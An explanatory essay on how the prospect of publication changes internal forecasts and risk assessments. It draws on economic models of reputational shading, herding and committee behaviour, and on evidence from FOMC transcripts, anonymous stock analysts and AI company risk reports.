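# How publishing internal forecasts and risk assessments changes the way they are made

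## What it means to disclose an internal forecast or risk assessment

An internal assessment is a forecast or judgement of risk that a company, central bank or public agency makes mainly to guide its own decisions. For example, a central bank's staff project inflation before the bank sets interest rates, and engineers estimate how likely a plant is to fail before managers decide whether to keep it running. Outsiders often want to see such work because the decisions affect them and they would like to check the reasoning. Those who prefer to keep it confidential tend to reply that people write less frankly when outsiders will read their work. Economists have studied this question in central banks and among stock analysts, and it now arises at AI companies, some of which publish assessments of the dangers of their own models.

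### One memo, four possible changes

Suppose a safety team at a chemical company believes that one of the company's plants has a 10% chance of a serious accident in the coming year. The team has drafted a memo giving the plant's managers that figure when it learns that the company will publish the memo next week.

Disclosure may change what the team *believes*. Expecting critical readers, an engineer rechecks the inspection records and finds that the draft counted two near misses twice. The team now thinks the chance is 7%, so it publishes a lower figure than it would have otherwise, without misstating its belief. Economists call this the discipline effect, meaning that people prepare better or work more carefully because others will see the work. Disclosure can also make the team's beliefs less accurate if members keep their doubts out of emails that might be released with the memo, because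 the team then pools less of what its members know.

The team may change what it writes while still believing the chance of an accident is 10%. It could write 5%, or replace the number with "low". It could also write 15%, so that an accident would not make it look foolish. Such choices reflect a reputational incentive, the forecaster's wish to be thought well informed, which can conflict with reporting an honest estimate. If outside consultants have already published a figure of 3%, the team might move its own number towards 3% to avoid being wrong alone (herding), or further away to appear to know something they don't (anti-herding). Economists have formal models of when to expect each. The conformity effect is a broader term for dissenting less, or using less private information, because others will see the work.

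The company may change what it edits out. For example, the team might write 10%, and the company's lawyers might delete the figure and the paragraph around it. Redaction, which means removing passages from a document before others see it, leaves a private version for people inside the organisation and a public version that the organisation releases.

Disclosure may also change what the team chooses to study, though probably not right away. The next year, remembering the newspaper coverage, the team might write about maintenance schedules instead of accident probabilities. A chilling effect occurs when fear of disclosure keeps people from expressing candid views or studying certain questions.

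An outsider who has only the published memo cannot tell whether lawyers cut a figure, the team lowered it, or the team never did the study. These changes do different kinds of damage, or none. If the lawyers cut the figure, managers can still use the 10% estimate, and only outsiders lose access to it. If the team lowered the figure, managers lose access too, unless someone tells them the real number privately, and then the company is basing decisions on a number nobody has written down. If the team never did the study, nobody has a number to share. The changes also interact. A team that trusts the lawyers to remove sensitive passages may write them more freely, while a team that expects the whole text to be published may leave them out of the first draft.

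Even a private forecast is an imperfect guide to what its authors believe. *What Is a 'Good' Estimate?*, a Communications of the ACM column on software projects, defines an honest estimate as one that reflects the estimator's best judgement, and describes project managers who complain of intense pressure to lower theirs. Some estimators lower the figure before anyone asks, to make it acceptable to the bosses who will decide, even though no publication is involved. The fair comparison for a published memo is therefore the memo that the same team would have written for its managers alone, including any shading to suit them.

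### The forms disclosure takes

An internal forecast or risk assessment can be published in many ways, which differ in who can read it, when they see it, how much of it they see, and whether they know who wrote it.

A published forecast can identify its author to varying degrees. The Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel of US economic forecasters, releases each member's projections under a confidential number. According to the Philadelphia Fed's *Frequently Asked Questions*, this anonymity has no exceptions, but each published survey also lists the names and affiliations of recent contributors, so readers know who is on the panel but cannot match a person to a forecast. Anonymity may be weaker in practice if readers can work out the author from other sources. An unsigned internal assessment hides the engineer who wrote it from the public but not from the engineer's manager,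 and it still carries the company's name.

Timing matters because immediate release, when an assessment is finished or soon after, comes while decisions based on it are still open. Delayed release comes after a fixed period, often of years. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, publishes transcripts of its meetings after five years, and the European Central Bank set a 30-year lag for the minutes of its governing council's meetings before 2015. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, argue that publication after five years could affect members mainly through their careers and standing, because a transcript that old can do little to shift what financial markets expect of future policy. With immediate release, the safety team would have to think about next week's share price, the neighbours and the insurers as well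 as its own reputation.

The amount disclosed also varies. Minutes summarise a meeting, while a transcript gives it word for word. In 2014 the Federal Reserve released both, the Bank of England released only minutes, and the European Central Bank released neither. Redactions are more misleading when readers cannot see that something is missing. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, the AI company Anthropic undertakes to disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version of its Risk Report, a periodic assessment of catastrophic risk from its models.

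The audience may be the public, a regulator or an external reviewer. The public can criticise, sue or sell its shares. A regulator may be able to close the plant, which gives the team's managers a stronger reason to care about the number and the team a stronger reason to get it right. Disclosure laws or a court may also later make the regulator's file public. An external reviewer is an outside body that sees non-public material and reports its own judgement of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators see the relevant information and publish their conclusions because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The organisation under review may then redact the reviewer's text. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, opens its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) with a note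 that Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

Disclosure can change a document only if its writers expect it while they are writing. An unexpected leak does not change the leaked memo, though it may well change the next one. A memo that is never disclosed may still be very cautious if its writers feared it would be.

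### The unseen private version

If a chemical company's published memo gives the chance of an accident as 5%, the team may have believed 10% and halved it for publication, started at 10% and then found an error, or believed 5% from the start. A researcher would need the memo the team would have written in private to know which happened, but outsiders usually don't have it, and often it was never written.

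Waiting to see whether the plant has an accident hardly helps. The probability of a year without one is 95% if the true annual chance is 5%, and 90% if it is 10%, so an accident-free year favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 1.06 to 1. Ten such years in a row, with the risk unchanged, would favour it by about 1.7 to 1. Even if the data did establish the true chance, they would not show what the team had thought it was.

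Researchers have found several ways round this, each of which puts something else in the place of the missing text.

The most direct way to learn what officials say in private is to wait for the archive to open. The Federal Reserve had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help staff prepare minutes, and members believed that the tapes did not survive. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, discovered and revealed that transcripts of the tapes had been in storage all along. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts and to release future ones after five years. Historians and economists can therefore read what members said when they thought that no outsider ever would. Most archives are weaker evidence, because they contain documents whose authors had at least some idea that they might become public. Archives also leave out studies that were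 never started.

The same episode is both a rule change and a natural experiment, which is a change in rules or circumstances, not made by researchers, that lets them compare behaviour with and without it. A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead because other things change too. The committee, for example, had different things to discuss in 1995 than in 1990 because the economy was different. Economists deal with this by finding a second group that lived through the same years but was less affected by the new rule, and subtracting its change from the first group's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters who became anonymous cut their average error from 8 points to 6, while forecasters who stayed named cut theirs from 8 to 7. The estimated effect of anonymity is then a reduction of one point, not two. This is a difference-in-differences design, and it assumes that without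 the new rule both groups would have changed by the same amount.

Lin's *Anonymous Forecasts* studies a switch to anonymous analyst research by Thomson Reuters, the financial information company, and compares the analysts affected with others who stayed named. Hansen and colleagues have no unaffected group because the new rule covered the whole committee at once, so they compare less experienced members with more experienced ones. They reason that observers have already made up their minds about veterans, who therefore have less to gain from impressing them. This is clever, but if veterans also respond to publication, the comparison measures only the difference between the two groups' responses, not the full effect.

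Forecasts from anonymous panels are another stand-in for private ones. A researcher can compare forecasts identified only by a number with forecasts of the same quantity, for the same date, that other people made under their own names. The two groups may differ, however, as may their reasons for taking part. An anonymous forecast is also not private, since its author knows it will appear in print and may simply submit the figure their employer has already published. Following one panel member over time helps a little, but it can also mislead. The Philadelphia Fed's *Caveats on Using the Individual Identification Numbers* warns that in the survey's early years, under previous organisers, one number may have stood for different forecasters. Some "individuals" vanish from the panel for a long stretch and then suddenly return.

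An experimenter can randomly assign participants to be told either that others will see their answers or that nobody will, so the comparison isn't skewed by who chose to disclose. Hansen and colleagues cite an experiment on transparency by Fehrler and Hughes. In a laboratory, the researcher can also control what evidence participants receive and so calculate what an honest participant should report, which nobody can do for a real safety team. But laboratory experiments are less realistic, because participants seldom have to worry about their careers, a share price or lawyers, and the session is over in an afternoon.

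Another source of evidence is testimony from people about what they did, or would do. Greenspan told a congressional committee in 1993 that prompt publication would leave the record "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Testimony is sometimes the only evidence about work that was never started, because only the people who dropped the idea know that they had it. It is also the easiest evidence to discount, because witnesses may misremember or not notice their own caution, and many have an interest in the answer, as Greenspan did in defending his own committee's confidentiality.

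Occasionally an outsider sees both the internal and public texts. METR (2025) received unredacted and redacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report, so it could judge the cuts directly. Such a comparison shows what redaction removed, but not whether expecting publication changed the unredacted draft, because the people who wrote that draft already knew a public version would follow.

### Accuracy, candour, effort and usefulness

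The question of whether publication makes assessments "better" is ambiguous, because a forecast can be good in several ways. The meteorologist Allan Murphy's *What is a good forecast?* (1993) sets out the standard division: consistency (candour), the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement; quality (accuracy), the match between forecasts and what then happened; and value (usefulness), the benefit to people who use the forecast in making decisions. Effort, the care and time that go into the work, is a separate consideration that comes from the economists' discipline effect. Publication could increase effort but reduce candour. For example, a team could spend a month on its data because the forecast will be published, conclude that the chance of an accident is 12%, and write 5%.

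A less candid forecast can be more accurate. Suppose the team's own estimate is 10%, but it reports a figure closer to the consultants' 3%. If the consultants had good evidence, the reported figure may well be closer to the truth than the team's own estimate. But a manager who wanted to weigh two independent opinions does not know that the team's figure now partly reflects the consultants' view.

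Accuracy scores are also poor at detecting a lack of candour about rare events. A common method squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an accident as 1 and no accident as 0, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is 10%, a forecaster who reports 10% can expect an average score of 0.0900, and one who reports 5% can expect 0.0925. It would take nearly 600 comparable forecasts for that gap of 0.0025 to reach two standard errors. A team that assesses one plant once a year will never make that many, though weather forecasters do in a couple of years. Yet if managers shut the plant whenever the reported risk exceeds 8%, reporting 5% instead of 10% would keep it open.

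A forecast's usefulness does not depend only on its accuracy. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, describes a computer model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. Most standard measures would score it poorly, though it might be very valuable to someone drafting a public forecast. A prediction of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is accurate but has little value to anyone. The site also says that when missing an event would have serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, deliberately forecasting it too often may be justified, even though those forecasts don't reflect what the forecaster believes. Inside an organisation, a tidier solution is to report the honest 10% and let the managers choose a low threshold for acting. Publication makes that harder because the memo now has readers whose potential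 losses and thresholds the team does not know, and a number that suits the plant's managers may be the wrong one for the people living next to it.

Effort is the hardest of the four to observe. Researchers rarely have timesheets, so they infer effort from the work itself. Hansen and colleagues take it as a sign of preparation when FOMC members use figures or cover a wide range of topics in the part of the meeting they prepare for. That seems reasonable, though a speaker who expects the transcript to be read in five years might also add statistics for show.

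## Why a published estimate may differ from a private one in theory

In 2006 the economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen showed that when readers already have some idea of the answer, a forecaster who wants a reputation for accuracy may have reason to publish something other than an honest estimate, even though the honest estimate has the smallest expected error. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) sets out the argument and extends it.

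### Wanting to look well informed

In a simple example, everyone expects inflation of 2% next year, and the uncertainty around that figure has a variance of 1. One forecaster also has private evidence, which economists call a signal, pointing to 4%, and its error also has a variance of 1. Because the two sources are equally reliable, the forecaster's best estimate is halfway between them, at 3%.

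Readers want to know how good the forecaster's evidence is, as well as where inflation is going. If they assume that a published forecast of 3% is honest, they can work out that it averages the 2% they already knew about and private evidence pointing to 4%. When the official figure arrives, they compare it with the 4%. The forecaster anticipates this and, having weighed everything, expects inflation of 3%, which would make the private evidence look a full point too high. The forecaster would do better if readers believed the evidence pointed to 3%. An honest forecaster with that evidence would publish 2.5%, so this one does too. The expected squared gap between the evidence readers infer and the outcome then falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

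The forecaster shades more when readers' expectations are firmer. If the variance around the 2% were 9 instead of 1, the honest forecast would be 3.8% and the shaded one about 3.6%. If readers shared no expectation, the forecaster would gain nothing by shading.

Even if readers learn this habit, no rule for recovering the exact evidence is stable, because the forecaster always wants them to infer something less striking than the truth. Suppose readers realise that forecasters move only a quarter of the way from 2% towards their evidence, not half. They now correctly read 2.5% as a sign of evidence for 4%. But a forecaster with that evidence wants them to infer evidence for 3%, and so publishes 2.25% instead. Readers adjust again, the forecaster moves to 2.125%, and the published numbers approach 2%, where readers can learn nothing about the evidence from them.

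A vaguer statement can be stable. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's solution, the forecaster credibly reveals whether the evidence lay above or below 2%, but not by how much. Someone with evidence for 4% has no reason to say "below". A reader who hears "above" should estimate inflation at about 2.56%, whether the evidence pointed to 2.1% or 5%. In this example, the reader's expected squared error is 1 with no forecast, 0.5 with an honest one, and 0.68 with the above-or-below version. The reader cannot recover the lost information by correcting the forecast. Economists call this reputational cheap talk. The talk is "cheap" because the words affect the forecaster only through what readers conclude about the forecaster's ability.

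On this theory, the safety team at the chemical company might replace its 10% with "low" or "elevated" once outsiders are going to judge its competence. Engineers also want to impress their managers, so the same pressure affects the private memo, but publication changes the audience. If the new readers have firm views about how safe chemical plants are, the team may feel more pressure to match those views, but it would feel little from readers who don't know what to expect.

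The argument also assumes that forecasters do not know how good their own evidence is. If they do know, they can show confidence by making a bold forecast, which pushes them away from the consensus. Marinovic and colleagues conclude that forecasters can end up overstating their differences from the consensus when the shared expectation is precise, and that they shade towards it when the outcome is very uncertain. The direction of the distortion is therefore hard to predict without knowing whether forecasters can judge their own evidence.

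### Wanting to stand out

Some forecasters care more about coming first than about looking competent. The *Wall Street Journal*, for example, ranks economists by the accuracy of their forecasts, and the winner gets most of the attention.

In a contest like this, with very many entrants and a prize that the winners share, the honest forecast of 3% has the best chance of being right, but many rivals will also have chosen 3% if it turns out to be correct. Moving slightly away from the public expectation hardly reduces the forecaster's chance of winning, because that chance changes little near its peak, but it noticeably reduces the number of people who would share the prize. If all the rivals were honest, the forecaster's best entry would be 4%, which ignores the public expectation entirely. The rivals can reason the same way, so the more extreme forecasts become crowded too. In equilibrium,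 someone with evidence for 4% publishes about 3.24%.

Readers who understand the contest can infer from a forecast of 3.24% that the forecaster's evidence pointed to 4%, and then work out the honest forecast. Exaggeration therefore misleads people who take the forecast at face value or misjudge how competitive the forecasters are, but it does not destroy information, as reputational shading can.

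Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives, reputation and winning the contest, in one model. In the inflation example, the forecaster publishes the honest 3% only if reputation has a weight of exactly 20% and the contest 80%. If the weight on reputation rises to 40%, the forecast drops to about 2.5%, and at 50% or more no forecasting rule fully reveals the forecaster's evidence. They conclude that judging forecasters only against one another might produce more informative forecasts than judging each on absolute accuracy.

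Contest theory suits economic forecasting, where dozens of people predict the same number. It seems much less relevant to a safety team that is the only group estimating the risk at its own plant.

Neither motive makes forecasts too optimistic on average, because the private evidence is as likely to fall below the public expectation as above it. A company publishing its own accident risk has a more obvious motive, which is to look safe. When Marinovic and colleagues add a reward for biasing the forecast in one direction, every forecast shifts that way, and shifts further when the forecaster's information is more precise. Readers who know the size of the reward can subtract the shift. In practice, they would have to guess how much the company wants to look safe, and it may well want this most when the news is bad.

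### Speaking second

Herding models describe experts who give their views one after another. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who care about their reputations in the labour market may copy earlier managers' investments and ignore substantial private information.

Two plant inspectors can stand in for the managers. Half of all inspectors are good and reach the right answer 90% of the time, the rest are right only 50% of the time, and no inspector knows which kind they are. An inspector's evidence is therefore right 70% of the time on average. Experience suggests that 60% of plants like this one are sound. The first inspector finds favourable evidence and publicly calls the plant sound, which raises the chance that it is sound from 60% to 78%.

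The second inspector's evidence points to a fault. It cancels out the first inspector's evidence, so the chance that the plant is sound goes back to 60%. An inspector who mainly wants events to prove them right will still say "sound", and would have said the same with favourable evidence. The second report therefore gives the managers no new information, although it looks like confirmation. If the managers would shut the plant when they thought the chance of a fault was above 30%, this changes their decision. They would put the chance at 40% and shut the plant if they had the second inspector's evidence, but without it they put the chance at 22% and keep the plant running.

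Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding also required good managers to tend to make the same mistakes. Disagreeing with a colleague then suggests that at least one of the two is not much good, which is a reason to agree. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that the original model needs this condition only in a special case. If exactly half of all plants were sound, conflicting evidence would leave the second inspector at 50%, and only the link between good inspectors' errors would give a reason to choose one answer over the other. If 60% were sound, the inspector would already have a reason to prefer one answer, so the link would not be needed. In theory, reputational herding therefore arises more easily than Scharfstein and Stein supposed.

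Some copying is sensible learning. Even an inspector with no career at stake might conclude that the plant is probably sound. But if the second inspector reports only that conclusion, the managers don't learn about the evidence against it. They need to hear "I found signs of a fault, but on balance I think it is sound", and an inspector worried about looking incompetent has a reason not to mention the signs of a fault.

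### Closing ranks

If both inspectors reported at the same moment, neither could copy the other, but both would still benefit from agreeing. Visser and Swank (2005), in *On Committees of Experts*, study a committee whose members reveal their views simultaneously and then vote on a project. The project would lose money on average, so the members should reject it unless they have good news about it. Competent members always read the project correctly, so two of them never disagree. The other members guess, and nobody knows who is competent.

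If two members each have a 50% chance of being competent, outsiders should raise that estimate to 60% when they learn that the two agreed and lower it to about 33% when they learn that they disagreed. A visible disagreement therefore hurts both members' reputations, including that of the one who turns out to be right. Visser and Swank quote Schultz, a former Federal Reserve governor: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public."

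The committee's decisions may also change. If the members ought to launch the project only when both have good news, outsiders who see a launch infer that the members agreed, and put each one's chance of competence at 60%. A rejection might follow from agreement or from a split, so outsiders who see one put the chance at about 45%. Members can therefore improve their reputations by launching a project they ought to reject. Public scrutiny here favours the unconventional choice, although people often assume that it makes committees timid.

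In this model, the private discussion suffers even though its minutes are secret and outsiders see only the decision. A member who wants the launch for reputational reasons may present the evidence to colleagues too favourably, and those who care most about their reputations have the strongest incentive to do so. In extreme cases, their colleagues stop listening to them.

Publishing the discussion could also make matters worse. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that if such a committee has to publish word-for-word transcripts, its members will hold pre-meetings out of public view. A complete transcript of the official meeting might then leave out the debate that took place beforehand.

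### Seeing the advice and seeing the outcome

In 1979 Bengt Holmström showed that more information about what an employee does never hurts an employer who can tie pay to that information. In *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, Prat (2005) studies an expert whose reward is instead the employer's opinion of their ability. In that case, the effect of more information depends on whether the employer sees the expert's action or only its consequences.

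Prat's numerical example can be applied to plant inspections. Suppose half of all plants have a fault and half of all inspectors are skilled. A skilled inspector always detects a fault, but judges a sound plant correctly only half the time. An unskilled inspector is right half the time on any plant. Finding evidence of a fault therefore raises the probability that an inspector is skilled from 1/2 to 3/5, while finding evidence of a sound plant lowers it to 1/3.

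If the company learns only whether the inspector was right, the inspector does best by following the evidence. The report is then correct 5/8 of the time, and the company learns something about the inspector's skill. If the company also sees what the inspector said, an honest report of "sound" can only hurt the inspector's reputation. If the plant turns out to have a fault, the company will know that the inspector is unskilled, because a skilled one would have found it. If the plant is sound, either report leaves the inspector's reputation unchanged. Every inspector therefore says "fault", so the reports are right half the time and the company learns nothing about who is skilled.

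This result supports secrecy only under certain conditions. If skilled inspectors were also right about sound plants at least three-quarters of the time, inspectors would still report honestly, and the company would do better by seeing the reports. Prat proves that revealing an expert's action does harm only when one finding reflects much better on the expert than the other. In this example, warning of a problem makes an inspector look better, which leads to false alarms. An industry that admires calm professionals might get false reassurance instead.

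Prat also finds that experts can stay honest when their advice is watched more closely if others are also more likely to see the consequences, because only the fear of visible failure deters them from saying what looks clever. This implies that an organisation should not reveal an action before its consequences, which favours delayed release over immediate release. Delaying by a year or two would do little for annual estimates of rare accidents, though, because an accident-free year is such weak evidence about the true risk that a team publishing the more convenient number has little reason to fear being proved wrong.

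*Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that letting outsiders see how things turned out can also lead to worse decisions when one kind of mistake costs more than the other. An inspector who is 80% sure that a plant is sound, and who wants to be proved right, will say "sound". But if running a faulty plant costs 20 times as much as shutting a sound one, the company should shut it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

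A published forecast can also be wrong because people act on it, even if the forecasters report exactly what they believe. If the safety team publishes its 10% risk estimate and the managers respond by making repairs, the true risk will be lower than 10%.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a public forecast could allow for its own effects and still come true. Palacio-Vera summarises their answer in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023). If *P* is the published forecast and *R(P)* is the outcome after people react to it, the forecast is correct when *P = R(P)*. Suppose a risk is 10% before anything is published, and each percentage point of published risk prompts repairs that remove half a point. A published forecast of 10% would be wrong, because the repairs would reduce the risk to 5%. The correct public forecast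 would be about 6.7%, because the repairs it prompted would reduce the risk to that same figure.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a theorem in topology to show that some published number will equal the result it produces if the reaction is continuous and stays within bounds. A graph makes this plausible for a single quantity. The horizontal axis shows the published risk and the vertical axis shows the resulting risk, both from 0 to 100%. Any unbroken curve from the left side to the right side must meet the diagonal, where the two risks are equal.

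Finding this point is harder than proving that it exists, because the forecaster must know how people will react to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. If each published percentage point removes only a quarter of a point of risk, the correct public figure is 8%, not 6.7%. Palacio-Vera notes that forecasters may never learn enough to find the right number. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not even exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

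Real decisions often have a sharp threshold, which breaks the continuity condition. Suppose the managers shut the plant if the published risk exceeds 8% and otherwise do nothing. Publishing a figure above 8% eliminates the risk, while publishing 8% or less leaves it at 10%, so no single published number can be correct. The team could avoid this problem by publishing a conditional estimate, such as "10% if the plant keeps running as it is". However, readers would have to notice the condition, and once the plant shuts, no outcome can test the estimate.

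*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* reaches a more hopeful conclusion, that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however predictions influence them. This depends on what "accurately" means, because forecasts can match the overall accident rate without being right for any single plant. A forecaster covering many identical plants could publish 8% for four-fifths of them and slightly above 8% for the others. The first group would keep running at a risk of 10% and the second would shut down, so the average risk would be 8%, as published.

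People's reactions can also make a forecast come true. Palacio-Vera distinguishes "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, from "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy are hermits. Among trackers, a public prediction that everyone believes can be correct even when a correct private one is impossible. For example, if a regulator tells depositors that a sound bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

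### Deciding not to find out

So far the expert has had some evidence and decided what to say about it, but an organisation can also decide not to collect the evidence.

In an invented example, a study costs a company 2 and has a 10% chance of finding a hazard. Knowing about the hazard is worth 100 because the company can fix it before an accident. If the result stays private, the expected benefit is 10, so the study is worth doing.

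Now the company must publish whatever it finds, and a published hazard would cost it 90 in lawsuits and lost orders. Finding the hazard is still worth 10 on balance, but a 10% chance of gaining 10 is worth only 1. The study costs 2, so the company does not do it. Nobody has lied or redacted anything, and the hazard is as likely to exist as before. Some of the 90 may be compensation that other people ought to receive, in which case the study would still be worthwhile for society.

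A penalty of 5 for failing to study the question would reverse the company's decision, because doing the study leaves it 1 worse off on average and refusing leaves it 5 worse off. Any penalty above 1 would be enough if it were certain. If outsiders notice missing studies only some of the time, a penalty of 5 works only when they notice more than 20% of the time.

The company might also look for a study that meets the requirement but is unlikely to find much. A superficial study that costs 0.5 and has a 1% chance of finding the hazard would leave the company only 0.4 worse off on average, so the company would prefer it to both the proper study and the penalty. A rule that requires a study therefore needs to set a standard for its quality. Rewards for good news could also help. If publishing a clean result from the proper study brought in more than about 1.1 in new business, the company would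 do that study without any penalty.

Most models of reputation take the evidence as given. *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) lets committee members acquire information before they deliberate and vote, and assumes that they care about both the decision and their reputation for expertise. The model is more relevant to how hard members work than to whether a company avoids a question, since people who want to look expert need not fear what their work will find. The same publication rule could lead engineers to prepare more thoroughly and their employer to commission fewer studies.

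### What data could show

The theories make different predictions, and some of them conflict.

| Mechanism | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Public forecasts are vaguer than private ones or closer to the prior consensus, and outcomes tend to fall further from that consensus than the forecasts did | The same people give equally precise and equally bold forecasts whether or not readers can judge them |
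| Contests | Forecasts move away from the consensus when only the winner gains, and outcomes tend to fall short of them | Forecasters are just as bold when nobody ranks them |
| Herding | People who see an earlier estimate suppress contrary evidence, especially if they have a reputation to build | People copy just as much with no reputation at stake, which would suggest ordinary learning |
| United fronts | After publication begins, recorded dissent falls and discussion moves off the record | Members dissent as often as before, on and off the record |
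| Visible advice | Experts conform more when release comes before the outcome than when it comes after | The timing of release makes no difference |
| Self-altering forecasts | Publishing a forecast changes the outcome, compared with similar cases where it stayed private | Outcomes are the same either way |
| Not looking | Companies run fewer or shallower studies where they must publish costly findings | The number and depth of studies stay the same |

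Many tests of the predictions about individuals compare published forecasts with the consensus and the actual outcome, or compare less experienced forecasters with more experienced ones. Marinovic and colleagues also suggest comparing anonymous surveys with named ones. Researchers have tested the predictions about committees using central bank records and laboratory experiments. Marinovic and colleagues point out that honest forecasts also cluster when private evidence is weak, so clustering alone does not establish herding. In the inflation example, honest forecasters would differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the variance of the errors in their evidence were 9 instead of 1, they would rely on it less, and the standard deviation would fall to 0.3 points.

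If a study finds no difference between public and private forecasts, forecasters may be ignoring their audience, or the wish to look competent and the wish to stand out may have opposite effects that cancel out. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by varying one incentive at a time, for instance by publishing forecasters' names without ranking them.

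## Field comparisons of named and anonymous forecasters

Stock analysts are good subjects for testing these theories because they make many forecasts and soon learn how accurate those forecasts were. An analyst at a brokerage predicts a company's earnings per share, and the company later reports the actual figure. Analysts also have a well-known reason to be optimistic, because many brokerages belong to investment banks, which companies pay to arrange share issues and takeovers. A flattering forecast may help the bank win that business.

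### Analysts whose names disappeared

In *Anonymous Forecasts*, Lin, Qiang Cheng, Tian Deng and Sterling Huang studied analysts whose names Thomson Reuters had removed from its forecast data. They found that after the change, these analysts' forecasts became less optimistic and more accurate than those of analysts who stayed named. The policy covered 88 brokerages, according to a summary of a talk by Cheng posted by Xiamen University (2023), and the gain in accuracy was statistically significant. The anonymous analysts also broadened their forecast range and issued bolder stock recommendations and target prices (predictions of a company's share price). The paper is due to appear in the *Review of Accounting Studies* as *Analyst Visibility and Earnings Forecasts Quality*, according to Lin's curriculum vitae (2026).

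Anonymity had a larger effect on analysts whom readers could not easily identify from other sources. This supports the idea that anonymity caused the improvement, since removing a name from one database does little if readers can find it elsewhere.

The effect was also stronger at brokerages that did not already do investment banking for the company. This is surprising, because a brokerage has more to lose by offending an existing client. Perhaps an existing client already knows the analyst and can complain directly to the bankers, whether or not the database names the analyst. A brokerage still hoping to win the client may depend more on its published forecasts to make a good impression.

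The researchers have offered two explanations for the improvement. *Anonymous Forecasts* concludes that anonymous analysts face less pressure from their brokerages to please clients. The summary of Cheng's talk instead presents the results as support for a "visibility-enhancing hypothesis", which seems to mean that analysts who had lost visibility worked harder to win it back. These explanations have opposite implications for disclosure. On the first, hiding analysts' names made them more candid. On the second, an organisation that hid its forecasters' names permanently and gave them no way to win recognition might not see the same benefit.

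The fall in optimism fits the first explanation better, because an analyst who wants attention has no particular reason to become less optimistic. The bolder recommendations could fit either one, since analysts may be bolder when they no longer fear a client's reaction or when they want to be noticed.

### Who could still see the names

It is not entirely clear which readers could no longer see the names. Thomson Reuters' *Product Change Notification* (2018) announced that the company would remove broker and analyst names from its historical files of individual forecasts in October 2018. The change applied to 88 "PreApproval" contributors, including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and many small firms, while "Open Access" contributors stayed named. According to the notice, Eikon, the company's desktop product for investors, would not change, but according to the summary of Cheng's talk, the names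 were removed on Eikon.

Eikon may have been changed separately. If it wasn't, investors could still see analysts' names on their screens, and mainly people who used the historical data lost access to them. In that case, it would be surprising if analysts changed their forecasts much. Even if Eikon was changed, analysts' own managers and clients who received their reports directly would still have known who made the forecasts.

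The start date is also uncertain. Law (2023), in *Good-Bye I/B/E/S (or Not?)*, found in the historical files that names had started disappearing in January 2017, well before the announced date, and at more brokerages than the 88 in the notice. A study that used October 2018 as the start would count some anonymous forecasts as named, and would usually underestimate the effect of anonymity as a result.

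Law also found that the change mainly affected forecasts for companies outside the United States. When anonymity peaked in August 2021, about 21% of annual earnings forecasts for those companies were anonymous, compared with about 1% for US companies. Law could identify the analysts behind about 56% of the anonymous forecasts by matching them with a separate file of stock recommendations, where most of the names remained. This may help to explain the bolder recommendations, since analysts who wanted attention could still get it there. However, Law's finding concerns the historical files and may not describe what investors saw on their screens.

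Thomson Reuters did not choose the 88 brokerages at random, so they may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to names. It explained the change partly by citing MiFID II, European financial rules that, from January 2018, made many fund managers pay for research separately from trading. A brokerage that has to sell its research separately might improve its forecasts whether or not they carry a name. If MiFID II affected the anonymous brokerages more than the others, some of that improvement would appear as an effect of anonymity in a difference-in-differences comparison.

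### Different forecasts for different readers

Other work on analysts suggests that the audience matters even when the author's name is known. *Do Sell-Side Analysts Say "Buy" While Whispering "Sell"?*, by Hirshleifer, Shi and Wu (2022), examines cases in which analysts publicly recommended a stock while fund managers connected to them sold it. Fund managers in China vote in a "star analyst" competition, and the researchers use these votes to measure whether analysts and managers were trading favours. If an analyst tells the public to buy while privately advising a fund to sell, the private advice is presumably closer to what the analyst believes. But researchers can't observe the private advice, so they infer it from the fund's trades, and a fund may sell for other reasons.

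Forecasts sold to a smaller audience also seem to be better. *Selective Information Channels for Investment Research* (2018) compares estimates in a widely used database with estimates in full research reports, which investors paid more to read. Across 140 companies between 2000 and 2011, the estimates in the reports were less biased and more accurate. The paper's explanation is that a biased number is harder to defend when the reasoning appears beside it, and that investors would stop paying for reports with inaccurate numbers.

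Writing a full report could also teach the analyst more about the company. That would explain the better accuracy, but would less obviously explain the lower bias. Brokerages chose which estimates to distribute through which channel, so the comparison does not establish that the smaller audience or the attached reasoning caused the difference. If the reasoning did help, that would be an argument for publishing the safety team's full memo and not only its 10% figure.

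### Economists with something to sell

Economists who forecast growth and inflation have less reason to flatter a particular company, but some benefit from publicity. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1997) analysed 20 years of US output forecasts from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that prints forecasts from many organisations. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster's, yet many forecasters regularly strayed far from it.

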